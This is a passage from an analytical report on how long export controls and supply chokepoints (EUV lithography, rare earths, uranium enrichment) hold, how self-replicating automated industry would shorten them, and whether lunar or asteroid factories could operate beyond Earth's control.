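|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's goal, according to Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | A commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| Experts cited by Jo | A viable EUV machine | Probably after 2036 |
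| ASML's own pace, applied to China's prototype | Commercial chips | 2043 |

The last row comes from simple arithmetic. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips followed 18 years later, in 2019. China should need less time because it knows that the machine works and has hired people who built it. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that success was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline".

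Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes two Korean professors who doubt China's claims of progress. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says that China announced a DUV machine a few years ago but that he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. He suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon says that state-backed projects need to show results and attract money.

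Making a few working chips is also much easier than making millions reliably, so even if the prototype produces its first chips in 2030, volume production would probably take some years more. If so, the control on EUV machines will have held for about 15 years, and if the doubters are right, for 20 or more. Reuters' sources said the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. That would be enough for an export control meant to preserve a five-year lead, although the lead might be smaller than it looks if Chinese firms can make good enough chips with DUV machines.

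### Rare earths, where rich countries were the target

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Neodymium and praseodymium go into the strongest permanent magnets, which electric cars, wind turbines and missiles all use, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep the magnets working at high temperatures. Many countries have the ore, but separating the metals takes hundreds of chemical steps, and turning them into magnets requires further specialised plants.

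In 2010 China mined more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. That July it sharply cut its export quota. In September, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near disputed islands, shipments to Japan reportedly stopped for about two months, though China denied ordering an embargo. Prices of some rare earths rose about tenfold by mid-2011.

Japanese firms drew on their stocks and redesigned products to use less of the metals. In 2011 a Japanese state agency and the trading house Sojitz agreed to put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company that had a mine in Western Australia and was building a separation plant in Malaysia. The plant began production in 2013. In California, Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine, which had once supplied much of the world.

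Then rare earth prices collapsed. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, the same year that China abolished its export quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Lynas survived with help from its Japanese backers. By the early 2020s, after more than a decade of effort, Japan had cut China's share of its rare earth purchases from about 90 per cent to about 60.

China used the chokepoint again in April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, by requiring export licences for seven of the scarcer rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within two months, some car makers had paused production lines for lack of magnets. In October, China announced broader rules that would also have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese material, then suspended them for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met. The April licensing requirement remained in force.

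Fifteen years after the first warning, China still mined about 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, separated about 90 per cent and made more than 90 per cent of the magnets. Lynas did not produce separated dysprosium in Malaysia until May 2025. Two months later, the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the new operator of Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. MP Materials planned a second magnet factory that would raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year from 2028, while China already made well over 200,000 tonnes. A magnet factory opened in Estonia in September 2025. Other countries could make magnets, but not nearly enough to replace China's.

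The price collapse suggests that a supplier can prolong its control by resuming exports after an embargo. When China's exports were scarce, investors had a reason to build mines and plants elsewhere. When the exports resumed, those plants had to compete with cheaper Chinese metal, and most could not. A permanent embargo would have protected them from that competition.

### Why copying takes so long

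In all three cases, materials were easier to obtain than people with the right experience. Centrifuge technology first spread beyond the Soviet Union when captured German and Austrian scientists went home in 1956 with the design memorized. Kemp found that experienced German engineers later gave Iraq and South Africa useful help, whereas Khan's drawings often misled the countries that bought them. China's EUV project also relied on people who had done the work before. Documents can describe a machine without explaining which tolerances matter or how to tell why a part failed.

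Networks of suppliers are the other lasting obstacle. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss, which needs its own specialised equipment and staff to make them, so a country trying to replace ASML has to replace many companies at once. Rare-earth mines depend in a similar way on the companies that buy their ore. A mine outside China is of little use if only Chinese buyers can separate its ore, which is why Mountain Pass sent its output to China for years. Automated factories might eventually supply plenty of labour, but their owners would still need the knowledge to do this specialised work.

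These obstacles shrink when a technology stays the same while general engineering improves. Kemp says the technical barrier to making centrifuges disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary tools had become more than good enough for the job. He concludes that "Half-century-old technology controls cannot possibly hold up forever." But ASML keeps improving its machines, so the most advanced ones stay ahead of the earlier version that China is copying.

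A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs only to reach a level that others reached in the 1940s, however much centrifuges improve elsewhere, while a state that wants the best chips has to catch up with competitors that keep improving theirs. The same delay can therefore protect a commercial or military lead but leave an old, dangerous technology within reach. A control meant to last for centuries, as the long reflection would require, is harder to maintain if the technology it forbids has a fixed threshold.

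Withholding supplies also gives buyers a reason to replace them. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because it feared that demand would exceed its capacity. This strengthened the case for domestic enrichment in countries that depended on American fuel. Japan invested in Lynas after the 2010 dispute, and China recruited foreign-trained chip engineers after American pressure on the Netherlands. China wanted a domestic chip industry anyway, but the controls made its success more urgent.

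Across the three cases, controls usually delayed the target and raised its costs, but rarely stopped a large, determined state altogether. The delays for such states range from under ten years to a little over twenty, and the chip and rare-earth cases are still ongoing.

### The attempts nobody sees

This evidence may make controls look weaker than they are, because people notice the states that got through. A government that weighs the consequences and never starts a programme leaves little trace. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other states from starting. According to a Brown University profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960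 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Reviewers of Miller's later book, in a roundtable published by the international security forum ISSF, agreed that the effect is hard to observe because leaders anticipate sanctions when they decide whether to pursue a bomb.

But Miller's evidence is stronger for threats than for supply controls. The American policy he studied, launched in 1976, made military and economic support conditional on giving up the bomb. It persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop programmes they had already started. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its rules two years later, so the subsequent fall in new programmes does not show which of the two caused it. Export controls might have discouraged some governments by making a programme slower and more expensive, but the fall would look much the same if they had discouraged none.

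Abandoned projects are not reliable evidence that controls work. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Acton describes an American attempt to enrich uranium with lasers. Its owners abandoned it in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion, although nobody had denied the United States anything it needed. If a country under embargo had given up on the same technology, observers might well have credited the embargo.

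Secrecy creates the opposite bias, because some states defeat a control long before anyone finds out. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only after the Soviet collapse, about 34 years later. Libya's programme went undetected for about 16 years. Any list of successful programmes may therefore leave some out and date others too late. The same applies to chips, since Reuters revealed the Shenzhen prototype months after the team had finished it.

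Averaging only the controls that have already failed would underestimate how long controls last, because others are still working. The ban on EUV sales to China has held since 2018 without a Chinese substitute in production, so its lifetime is at least eight years and may be much longer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is only about 50 years old, and most states never seriously tested its rules, so its record cannot show whether any supply control could hold for a century.

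## Which specialised inputs would stay scarce once factories can build factories?

A country that loses access to an input has to learn how to make it and then make enough of it. Factories that build factories directly speed up the increase in production but help much less with the learning. Self-copying industry would therefore shorten the useful life of some supply controls far more than that of others.

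### Making the first one and making enough

The lifetime of a chokepoint, T, is the sum of the times these two tasks take:

T = F + (1/g) × ln(S/s)

Here F is the time from the start of the embargo until the country has a first working copy, s is its capacity at that point, S is the capacity it needs, and g is the growth rate of its industry. If s is 1 per cent of S and g is 0.59 a year, Binder's lower estimate for an automated economy that reinvests everything, the scale-up takes about 7.8 years (the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, divided by 0.59). If the first copy took 12 years, the control would last just under 20 years, and it would last 12 even if growth were infinitely fast.

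The table gives the scale-up time alone, in years. The slowest rate is roughly what present solar panels would allow.

| First capacity as a share of the need | Growth of 0.95 a year | Growth of 0.59 a year | Growth of 0.38 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| 0.1% | 7.3 | 11.7 | 18.2 |

Making enough rare-earth magnets is almost entirely a problem of scale. Several countries already know how to make them, so F is close to zero. China's output is roughly twenty times what MP Materials plans to produce, and an industry growing at a rate of 0.59 per year could close that gap in about five years. China remains dominant after fifteen years of ordinary effort by other countries to catch up.

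The main obstacle to building EUV machines is know-how. If China's prototype prints its first working chips in 2030, F will have been 12 years, and faster growth would not have shortened it unless it also sped up the learning. For some buyers, the scale-up hardly matters. An army that needs a few thousand advanced chips for its missiles could get them from one pilot line, so for that purpose the control stops being effective soon after the line works.

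The formula can err in both directions. A small industry that a government favours can grow faster than the rest of the economy by drawing engineers, steel and machine tools from other industries. China's planned output of immersion DUV machines, for example, rises fourfold between 2026 and 2027, a growth rate of about 1.4. But the need for an input can also grow. If the whole economy grows at 0.59 a year and uses chips in proportion, a chip industry that also grows at 0.59 never catches up, so the g in the formula has to be the difference between the two rates.

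### The dispute about chips

A reader of Binder's first essay had been assuming that doubling cutting-edge chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doing it every year with current technology might be tricky. The reader did not expect this to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, but wanted to see the bottleneck analysed. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chip production is "not that large a fraction of the physical capital required", even if costs are high, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by producing more. He added that he had not investigated this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector.

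Binder's appendix assumes that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips replaces about 130 workers. Replacing all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would therefore take about 1.2 million servers, or 10 million chips. Including the data centres, that would cost about $520 billion, or 1.5 per cent of the $34 trillion of productive capital in his model. If a worker's job takes ten times as much computing, the share is 15 per cent. At a hundred times, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the servers would cost more than all the other capital combined. Binder accepts that a thousandfold cost could be a strong drag on growth, but he expects computing costs to fall too quickly for it to last.

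An economy growing at 0.59 a year expands about 3.3-fold in the two years it takes to build a chip plant, so its owners have to start work today on the plants it will need at that size. Tying up that much capital in unfinished plants is affordable when chips are 1.5 per cent of the total and very expensive when they are 15 per cent.

A cheap input can still stop growth if nobody can make enough of it. In Binder's tables, more money always buys more chipmaking equipment, but only one firm sells EUV machines and only one makes their mirrors. One reader made the same point, writing that everything depends on whether extra spending can make up for the difficulty of hugely expanding a very complex sector, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first.

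The AI boom is a partial test of whether spending can relieve shortages. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, one year of Nvidia's revenue nearly equals what the five largest chip-equipment firms spent on research and plant over 25 years, so customers could pay for a far larger equipment industry. Yet TechInsights reports that chip equipment is growing slowly, and that the chip market is growing at only 11 per cent in constant dollars, with rising prices accounting for much of the boom. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, lists the shortages that have held back AI computing: advanced packaging in 2023, power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, and processor and memory wafers from 2026. Each gave way to the next within about two years, which fits Binder's view.

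According to the notes, EUV machines are expected to be the limit from 2028 to 2030, with ASML's output rising from about 70 a year to about 100 by 2030. Measured from 2026, output would grow roughly 9 per cent a year, compared with the 80 per cent implied by Binder's rate. ASML may be expanding slowly because it fears idle plants after a bust. If so, it could expand faster for a buyer who guaranteed the orders.

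The same notes allow a rough check on the reader's guess about the fourth doubling. They give estimates of about 700 EUV machines in use by 2030 and 3.5 machines needed for each gigawatt of AI chips, apparently per year. If every machine worked on AI chips, the fleet could produce 200 gigawatts of them a year. Binder's 1.2 million servers would draw about 15 gigawatts, so one year of output would replace a workforce 13 times the size of America's. That is between three and four doublings, close to the reader's guess. If a job takes ten times the computing that Binder assumes, the same output would replace little more than one American workforce, and EUV machines would become the bottleneck almost at once.

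The disagreement is largely about how much computing it takes to replace a worker, which the exchange did not settle. The exchange also did not address an embargo, since an embargoed country would own none of the 700 machines.

Another reader suggested that although EUV might be hard to scale up quickly, larger and older chip designs would be very doable. The Economist's *AI has returned chipmaking to the heart of computer technology* (2024) put over 90 per cent of existing chipmaking capacity at process nodes of 7 nanometres or more, where chips are easier to make. (A node is a generation of chipmaking, named after a nominal feature size.) Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a summary of the Patel interview, gives the example of China's 7-nanometre chips, which are made on DUV machines by repeated exposure.

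Making chips without EUV reduces their performance moderately. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip that TSMC made without EUV, does about a third as many calculations a second as the H100. On Binder's central estimate, an economy restricted to such chips would need about 30 million of them to replace the American workforce, rather than 10 million H100s, and more electricity to run them. A country that already has AI able to do the work could manage this. A ban on EUV sales could therefore fail to stop a self-copying industry from growing but still keep the best chips scarce, which matters if the ban is meant to slow a rival's development of more capable AI. If computing needs turn out to be at the high end of the range, the older chips would be a much poorer substitute, and the ban would slow the industry as well.

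### Falling ore grades and their substitutes

Even without embargoes, an industry that keeps doubling needs more metal each time. According to the summary of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, raw-material scarcity "isn't a hard barrier", which is easy to accept for the most common metals. Iron ore reserves contain about 88 billion tonnes of iron, and the poorest ores are still about half as rich as the best. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust.

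Copper is harder to supply. Mined ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. In Chile, ore grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013 while the mines' energy use rose by 46 per cent. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings would mean mining some 800 million tonnes, about as much as in all of history. Binder assumes that halving the grade doubles the rock and the mining equipment needed per tonne of copper. On that assumption, an economy five times today's size would be mining ore of about 0.25 per cent with twice the equipment per tonne of copper, and one ten times today's size would be mining 0.15 per cent ore with 3.3 times the equipment.

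Beyond that point the geology may change abruptly. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper, nickel, zinc and gold occur in two forms. In ore, the metal sits in distinct mineral grains, and a mill can crush the rock and float the grains off. In ordinary rock, metal atoms replace other atoms inside silicate crystals, and a refiner has to break down the crystals chemically to free them. Skinner expected little material in between. Binder's appendix puts this mineralogical barrier at a copper concentration of about 0.1 per cent and the jump in energy use at 100 to 1,000 times.

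The barrier may arrive sooner than Binder's tenfold case implies. An economy ten times the size of today's that used copper the same way would contain about 8 billion tonnes of it, but he cites estimates of 5 to 6 billion tonnes for all copper resources, including undiscovered ones. He says his smooth extrapolation probably breaks down there. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, an economy expands tenfold in about four years, so a self-copying industry would have to move away from copper almost as soon as it was running at full speed.

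Aluminium can replace copper in most uses. It conducts 61 per cent as well as copper for the same cross-section and weighs about a third as much, so an aluminium cable that carries the same current has 1.6 times the cross-section and half the weight. Most overhead power lines already use it. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger. Smelting takes about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne, so replacing all 23 million tonnes of copper mined each year with half that weight of aluminium would take about 170 terawatt-hours, roughly half a per cent of the world's electricity. Restricting copper would therefore raise a growing industry's costs but would be a poor way to stop it.

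Gold and silver are harder to replace. A reader of Binder's essay estimated in a quick calculation that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Nobody would do that, since other things could replace them in jewellery and bullion. But chipmakers use gold because it resists corrosion, and the reader thought a substitute for this use might be hard to find.

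People hold about 200,000 tonnes of gold above ground, and electronics uses roughly 300 tonnes a year, so the stock would last more than 600 years at today's rate. If that use grew at 0.59 a year, with no savings and no new mining, the stock would last ten years. Thinner plating and recycling would make it last longer, but each halving of the gold in a circuit board would allow only one more doubling of production, which takes 1.2 years.

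The metals that matter most for a supply control come from a few places. Dysprosium, which heat-resistant magnets need, comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar and always occurs mixed with other rare earths. Binder proposes mining and processing 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium needed and stockpiling the rest. A self-copying industry could tolerate that waste, but it would still need suitable ore, and magnets without rare earths store about a tenth as much energy.

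Iridium comes from three mining regions, in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe, and the world produces 7 to 8 tonnes a year. One type of hydrogen plant needs about 400 kilograms of it per gigawatt, so a year's supply would equip fewer than 20 gigawatts. An older type, the alkaline electrolyser, needs none. Building more factories would not change where the ore lies, but whether the owners of such deposits could hold back an automated industry depends on how good the substitute is.

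Binder's main text allows a fourfold expansion, but his appendix implies that oil would run out sooner, because it includes the oil that trucks, ships and chemical plants use during the expansion. He estimates that doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels left, and that tripling it would take nearly all of them or more than remain. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and manufacturers can turn gas or coal into liquid fuel. An oil embargo today causes an immediate shortage, but it would lose its force as an automated industry electrified, because that industry would have to give up oil within a few years anyway.

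### What copying cannot multiply

Some inputs are fixed however many factories exist. The Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy. Energy use could therefore double about 13 times before reaching that limit, which would take about 15 years for an industry growing at 0.59 a year. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chip production could grow further, by about five orders of magnitude on Earth's energy, presumably because chips use only a small part of the energy consumed today. It estimates that capturing all the energy the sun emits would add another nine orders of magnitude, which would require collectors in space.

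Sunlight limits growth, but no country can cut off another's supply, because every country has some of its own. Small countries would reach the limit first. If the Netherlands covered all its land with solar panels that convert a fifth of the light, it would get roughly eight times the energy it now uses. That allows three doublings, or about three and a half years at a growth rate of 0.59, after which it would have to import energy, build at sea or rely on nuclear power. Land limits growth in the same way. A large country can keep doubling for a decade longer than a small one, and a rival with little territory depends on countries with more, however capable its factories are.

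Factories cannot make uranium, but they could extract it from ordinary rock, which contains a few grams per tonne. Enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon requires about six tonnes of natural uranium, or roughly two million tonnes of average rock if the process recovers everything. The largest copper mines move that much material in a few days, although they do not have to dissolve it. This would be far too expensive for a small country today, but an industry many times larger than any that now exists might be able to afford it. Reactors can also turn common uranium-238 into plutonium. Refusing to sell ore would then no longer work, and controls would have to focus on enrichment and reprocessing plants. This conclusion is inferred from the abundance of uranium and does not address how quickly such a country could be caught.

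Unlike most specialised inputs, biological samples can be hard to obtain but are quick to multiply. Officially, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the virus that causes smallpox, and building more steelworks would not help another country get a sample. But living things already copy themselves, so one leaked vial could be scaled up almost immediately, which would end the control. An extinct species whose genome nobody recorded cannot be recovered, but where a genome is public, laboratories may be able to rebuild the organism from synthetic DNA. Controllers then have to watch DNA suppliers as well as the freezers where samples are kept.

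### Know-how and waiting

Learning to make a first copy takes skill and time, which replication does not directly supply. Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than software research, partly because chip specialists learn through apprenticeship and have to test ideas on physical equipment. It estimates delays of about three months to train a new leading AI model, many months to get new chip technology into factories and produce a stock of chips, and years to build new chip plants. AI might shorten these delays, for instance by finding faster ways to build plants, but Forethought does not estimate by how much.

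A large workforce saves time when tests can run side by side, but not when each test depends on the result of the last. A wafer takes about three months to pass through a leading-edge plant. If engineers need 20 test runs to get a new process working, and each run depends on the one before, the work takes five years however many plants they own. If 15 of the runs could go alongside the others, leaving five rounds, it would take 15 months. Self-copying industry could supply the extra test lines this requires, and so speed up learning as well as production. Forethought says in its note on the industrial explosion that some kinds of technology may not accelerate until that explosion has begun, because researchers lack the physical infrastructure for their experiments. How few rounds a superhuman engineer would need may be the most important unknown about F.

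*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by someone with more than three years' experience of deploying AI in chip plants, gives the most specific estimate. It predicts that human-level AI would raise the growth of advanced chip output from 14 per cent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent. Even at the top of that range, a producer that started with 1 per cent of the capacity it needed would take about 27 years to reach the full amount, compared with 7.8 years at Binder's rate. The author calls the estimate ultimately a guess. It covers only the next two or three years, too short a period for robots to have built many new plants, so it is better evidence about the start of an industrial explosion than about its later stages.

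Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people will limit chip manufacturing over the decade to 2034, although they think a significant expansion is plausible. AI could relieve this kind of shortage best, since a program that has learned a technician's skill can run in thousands of places at once. It would help less with a shortage of time on real wafers. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* adds that chipmaking is about as mature as any industry and already works close to physical limits, so researchers may find few easy gains. That would slow the leaders more than the imitators, making the leaders easier to catch.

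The history of EUV is consistent with both views. Engineers at Sandia, an American government laboratory, unveiled a test machine in April 2001, according to *EUV*, a chapter of an online history of chipmaking. The first commercial chips came 18 years later. Some of that time went on experiments that nobody could hurry, and some on waiting for customers and money, which an automated economy would have in abundance. Forethought puts the odds at about 65 per cent that research on chip technology could speed itself up, citing the record that each doubling of research effort has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. But that record comes from firms that already had the know-how. It does not measure how fast an outsider could acquire it, and no one has yet observed AI researchers acquiring it.

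*The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog post, claims that even a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip supply chain for at least 10 to 20 years. Human engineers would need about that long under the more pessimistic forecasts for China's programme. The figure is a reasonable guess if AI shortens the learning only a little, but it is too long if AI can cut the number of test rounds severalfold.

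### How long each input might stay scarce

The timescales below assume full automation has already arrived and industry grows at 0.59 a year. "Sourced" means a named author gives the figure, and "inferred" means it follows from the arithmetic above or from general knowledge.

| Input | What makes it scarce | Does copying factories remove the cause? | Rough timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips | Few people can build EUV machines and their mirrors | Only once a first machine works | 10–20 years (sourced: *The Silicon Leash*, on weak evidence) |
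| Chips of 7 nanometres and larger | A few firms make the DUV machines | Mostly | 3–6 years (inferred) |
| Rare-earth magnets | Too few factories outside China | Yes, except for the dysprosium | About 5 years (inferred) |
| Copper | Falling ore grades | No, but aluminium replaces most uses | Runs short by a tenfold economy, after about 4 years (inferred from Binder's figures) |
| Gold for electronics | Few rich deposits | No, though existing bullion delays the shortage | About 10 years (inferred) |
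| Oil | Half the recoverable total is gone | No, but electricity, gas and coal can replace it | Runs short between a doubling and a fourfold economy (sourced: Binder) |
| Land and sunlight | Fixed area | No | About 15 years to the global ceiling, sooner for small countries (inferred) |
| Uranium | Few rich deposits | Partly, because a larger industry can use poorer rock | Decades at most (inferred) |
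| Unique biological samples | One or two holders | No | Indefinite, until a leak or a synthetic copy (inferred) |
| New chip plants | Construction takes a fixed time | No, though owners can start more of them early | 2 years or more each (sourced: Web Directions) |

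## Could industry on the Moon or the asteroids escape control from Earth?

A factory on the Moon or an asteroid would be outside any country's territory and far from the inspectors, customs officers and, in the last resort, aircraft that can reach a factory on Earth. That makes space the obvious refuge for an owner whose seed other governments want to stop. Industry there would escape control only if it could run without shipments from Earth, and if people on Earth either couldn't find it or couldn't stop it.

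### Twelve tonnes over twenty years

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2012) set out the plan that most later designs refer to. To reduce launch costs, they would land a smaller set of machines on the Moon instead of a complete factory like the 100-ton seed in the 1980 NASA study. This set could not copy itself, but it would build cruder machines from lunar material. They expect the early lunar-made machines to resemble those of the 1700s and later ones to match present-day machines within a few decades, since engineers on Earth already know the steps.

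The first landing weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It holds a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. From there the plan runs as follows:

| Generation | Who runs it | What it can make | What still comes from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators on Earth | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | The whole set |
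| 2 | Operators on Earth | The same, in larger amounts | Finished boxes of electronics |
| 2.5 | Operators on Earth | Plastics, rubber, simple electronic parts | Finished boxes of electronics |
| 3 | Operators on Earth, with trials of autonomy | Circuit boards, larger chemical plants | Chips |
| 4 | Robots under close supervision | Machines for printing chips | Chips |
| 5 | Robots under loose supervision | Chips, robots, spacecraft | About 1 per cent of the electronics |
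| 6 | Robots, almost alone | Everything | Nothing |

The second generation is worse than the first because its machines are made of poor alloys. They have to be about 2.5 times as heavy to be strong enough, so they take longer to make. The third generation must also build 80 tonnes of construction equipment, because chip-making needs dust-free buildings. The fifth builds six spacecraft that carry 72 tonnes of robots and machinery to the asteroid belt.

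Metzger and colleagues modelled two schedules for building industry on the Moon. If every generation of machines works at full speed for two years, Earth has to land 41 tonnes, and the industry grows to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. If the machines run at half speed, Earth lands only 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the industry grows to 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The slow schedule needs less cargo because every extra set of machines requires more electronics from Earth until the Moon can make its own. Once it can, they expect the industry to triple every year, doubling about every seven and a half months.

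The cheap schedule therefore keeps the industry small during the years when it depends on Earth, which makes it easier to control. But the shipments of electronics it needs soon become very light. The first set contains about 390 kilograms of electronics. If later sets use the same amount, meeting the plan's targets would mean importing about 39 kilograms per set in the third generation, 20 in the fourth and 4 in the fifth. In the fifth generation, one tonne of electronics would equip 250 sets. An embargo could end the project if it began in the second generation, but by the fifth a single lander might already have delivered more electronics than the owner would ever need.

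### Checking the first step

The twenty-year schedule depends on how fast the first machines can make parts. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, dated October 2026, recalculates this stage from the published equipment list. The set weighs 7.675 tonnes and draws 64.36 kilowatts. If each printer lays down half a kilogram an hour and has power 70 per cent of the time, the set makes 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. The paper then repeats the calculation with weaker assumptions. The last column below adds a simple estimate of how long the set would take to make a successor 2.5 times its weight.

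| Assumption | Parts per year | Time to make the second generation |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 24.5 tonnes | 9 months |
| One part in five fails inspection | 19.6 tonnes | 12 months |
| Power 40 per cent of the time | 14.0 tonnes | 16 months |
| Printers run at 0.1 kilograms an hour | 4.9 tonnes | 4 years |
| All three weaker assumptions | 2.24 tonnes | 8 to 9 years |

The weaker assumptions are plausible. Metzger and colleagues wrote that the printers on sale at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and that at that speed a generation could need ten years to produce the next. If all five steps up to the fifth generation took that long, the Moon would not make its own chips for half a century. They suggested printing moulds and casting parts in them, which should reach a kilogram an hour. Some machines on Earth already deposit metal faster than that, though not in a vacuum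 and not with alloys made from Moon dust. Growth also depends on where the machines land, because location affects their power supply. A few ridges near the poles get sunlight for most of the month, while a site near the equator would lose more than nine-tenths of the growth.

The recalculation covers only the first set, so it doesn't test the six-generation forecast, whose later steps are the doubtful ones. The plan relies on robots being able, after a couple of decades of progress in robotics, to build chip-printing machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The first lunar chips would be much less dense than Earth's, which makes the task easier than copying an EUV machine. Even so, an owner who can't build chip-making equipment on Earth would be trying to build it for the first time on the Moon, 384,000 kilometres from Earth's supply of spare parts.

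Breakdowns are the other gap. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, concedes that the model may be "far too simplistic" if hardware fails with nobody there to repair it. Robots at the time could not diagnose and repair other robots, so one broken digger might halt the work until a replacement arrived, and the replacement might break in the same way. He therefore wants astronauts on site in the early decades. He estimates the cost, including a lunar outpost, at under 30 per cent of the combined civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station. A few large governments could afford that, but not a smuggler or a small state. An outpost with a crew would also need regular flights, which others could block.

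### Designs that lean on Earth, and one that stops by itself

Metzger reads the 1980 lunar factory design as able to make only 80 per cent of its own mass, so each new 100-ton factory would need 20 tons from Earth. Ten doublings would then take more than 20,000 tons of imports. Making everything on the Moon would require more manufacturing processes and a heavier seed, so he prefers to build up in stages.

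*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* proposes a factory that would keep that dependence for a long time. Many people working at computers on Earth would run the lunar version, and astronauts would run those on Mars, Mercury or in the asteroid belt, with crews growing as the factory grows. Its author thinks a fully independent factory may have to wait until people have already settled the solar system. Designing just the part of the guided factory that shapes and assembles metal and plastic might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

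A large staff on Earth would be hard to conceal. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* gives the example of 100 robots that each need one half-hour intervention a day, or 50 operator-hours in total. At the same rate, the 100,000 robots in Metzger's fast schedule would keep more than 6,000 people busy on eight-hour shifts. Reducing each intervention to five minutes would cut that to about 1,000. An owner who wants to escape control has to replace these people with software, as the sixth generation in Metzger's plan is supposed to do.

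Jensen's asteroid design does not make chips in space. One rocket carries enough circuit-board modules for about 3,000 robots, which build and tend some 23,500 simpler machines, namely trucks, rock crushers and solar furnaces. These run on springs and heat engines, and follow programs built into gears and cams. Gears can be made from impure metal with errors of a millimetre, whereas chips need very pure materials and far finer work. Jensen estimates that local material would supply 95 to 99 per cent of the mass. The robots need no operators, so cutting the radio link would not stop them. But the number of modules limits the number of robots, so a controller who had inspected the rocket before launch would know how large the industry could get.

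| Design | Sent at the start | Sent later | Effect if Earth stops sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 factory, as Metzger reads it | 100 tons | 20 tons per copy | Copying stops when stocks run out |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes | 4 to 33 tonnes, mostly early | Fatal early, minor late |
| Guided factory | Not fixed | Complicated machinery, and people beyond the Moon | Growth stops |
| Jensen | One rocket | Nothing | None, but growth ends at about 3,000 robots |

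Independence also requires more than a high closure ratio. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* counts expert advice, software checks and the reference pieces that keep measuring instruments accurate as support from Earth if a site can't do without them. An owner could stockpile for some of these needs. For 20 machines that each last 30 years on average, eight spares would cover a five-year embargo with 99 per cent confidence if failures are independent. A fault in software shared by all 20 would invalidate that calculation.

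### What the ground lacks

Most of the Moon's surface is rich in oxygen, silicon, iron, aluminium, calcium and magnesium but poor in hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, which are used to make plastics, rubber, fuel and many industrial chemicals. Polar craters that never get sunlight hold ice containing all three. The discovery of this ice removed an old objection to lunar industry, but Metzger and colleagues consider the ice limited and want most of the industry to move to the asteroids as soon as it can.

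Copper is also scarce, at 14 parts per million in the soil of the dark plains. Ellery, in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting*, lists substitutes for this and other missing materials. Nickel, or an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt, would replace copper wire, and electromagnets with silicon-steel cores would replace rare-earth magnets. The substitutes perform less well, since nickel conducts only about a quarter as well as copper. Some of the metals would have to come from iron-nickel asteroids that struck the Moon long ago and are now buried, in places identifiable by their unusually strong gravity.

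Asteroids vary more. Jensen sorts them into three groups by the way they reflect light:

| Type | Share of asteroids | Plentiful | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (carbon-rich) | More than 75% | Oxides, water, carbon compounds | Free metal |
| S (stony) | Under 17% | Silicates and other oxides, some free iron and nickel | Water, carbon |
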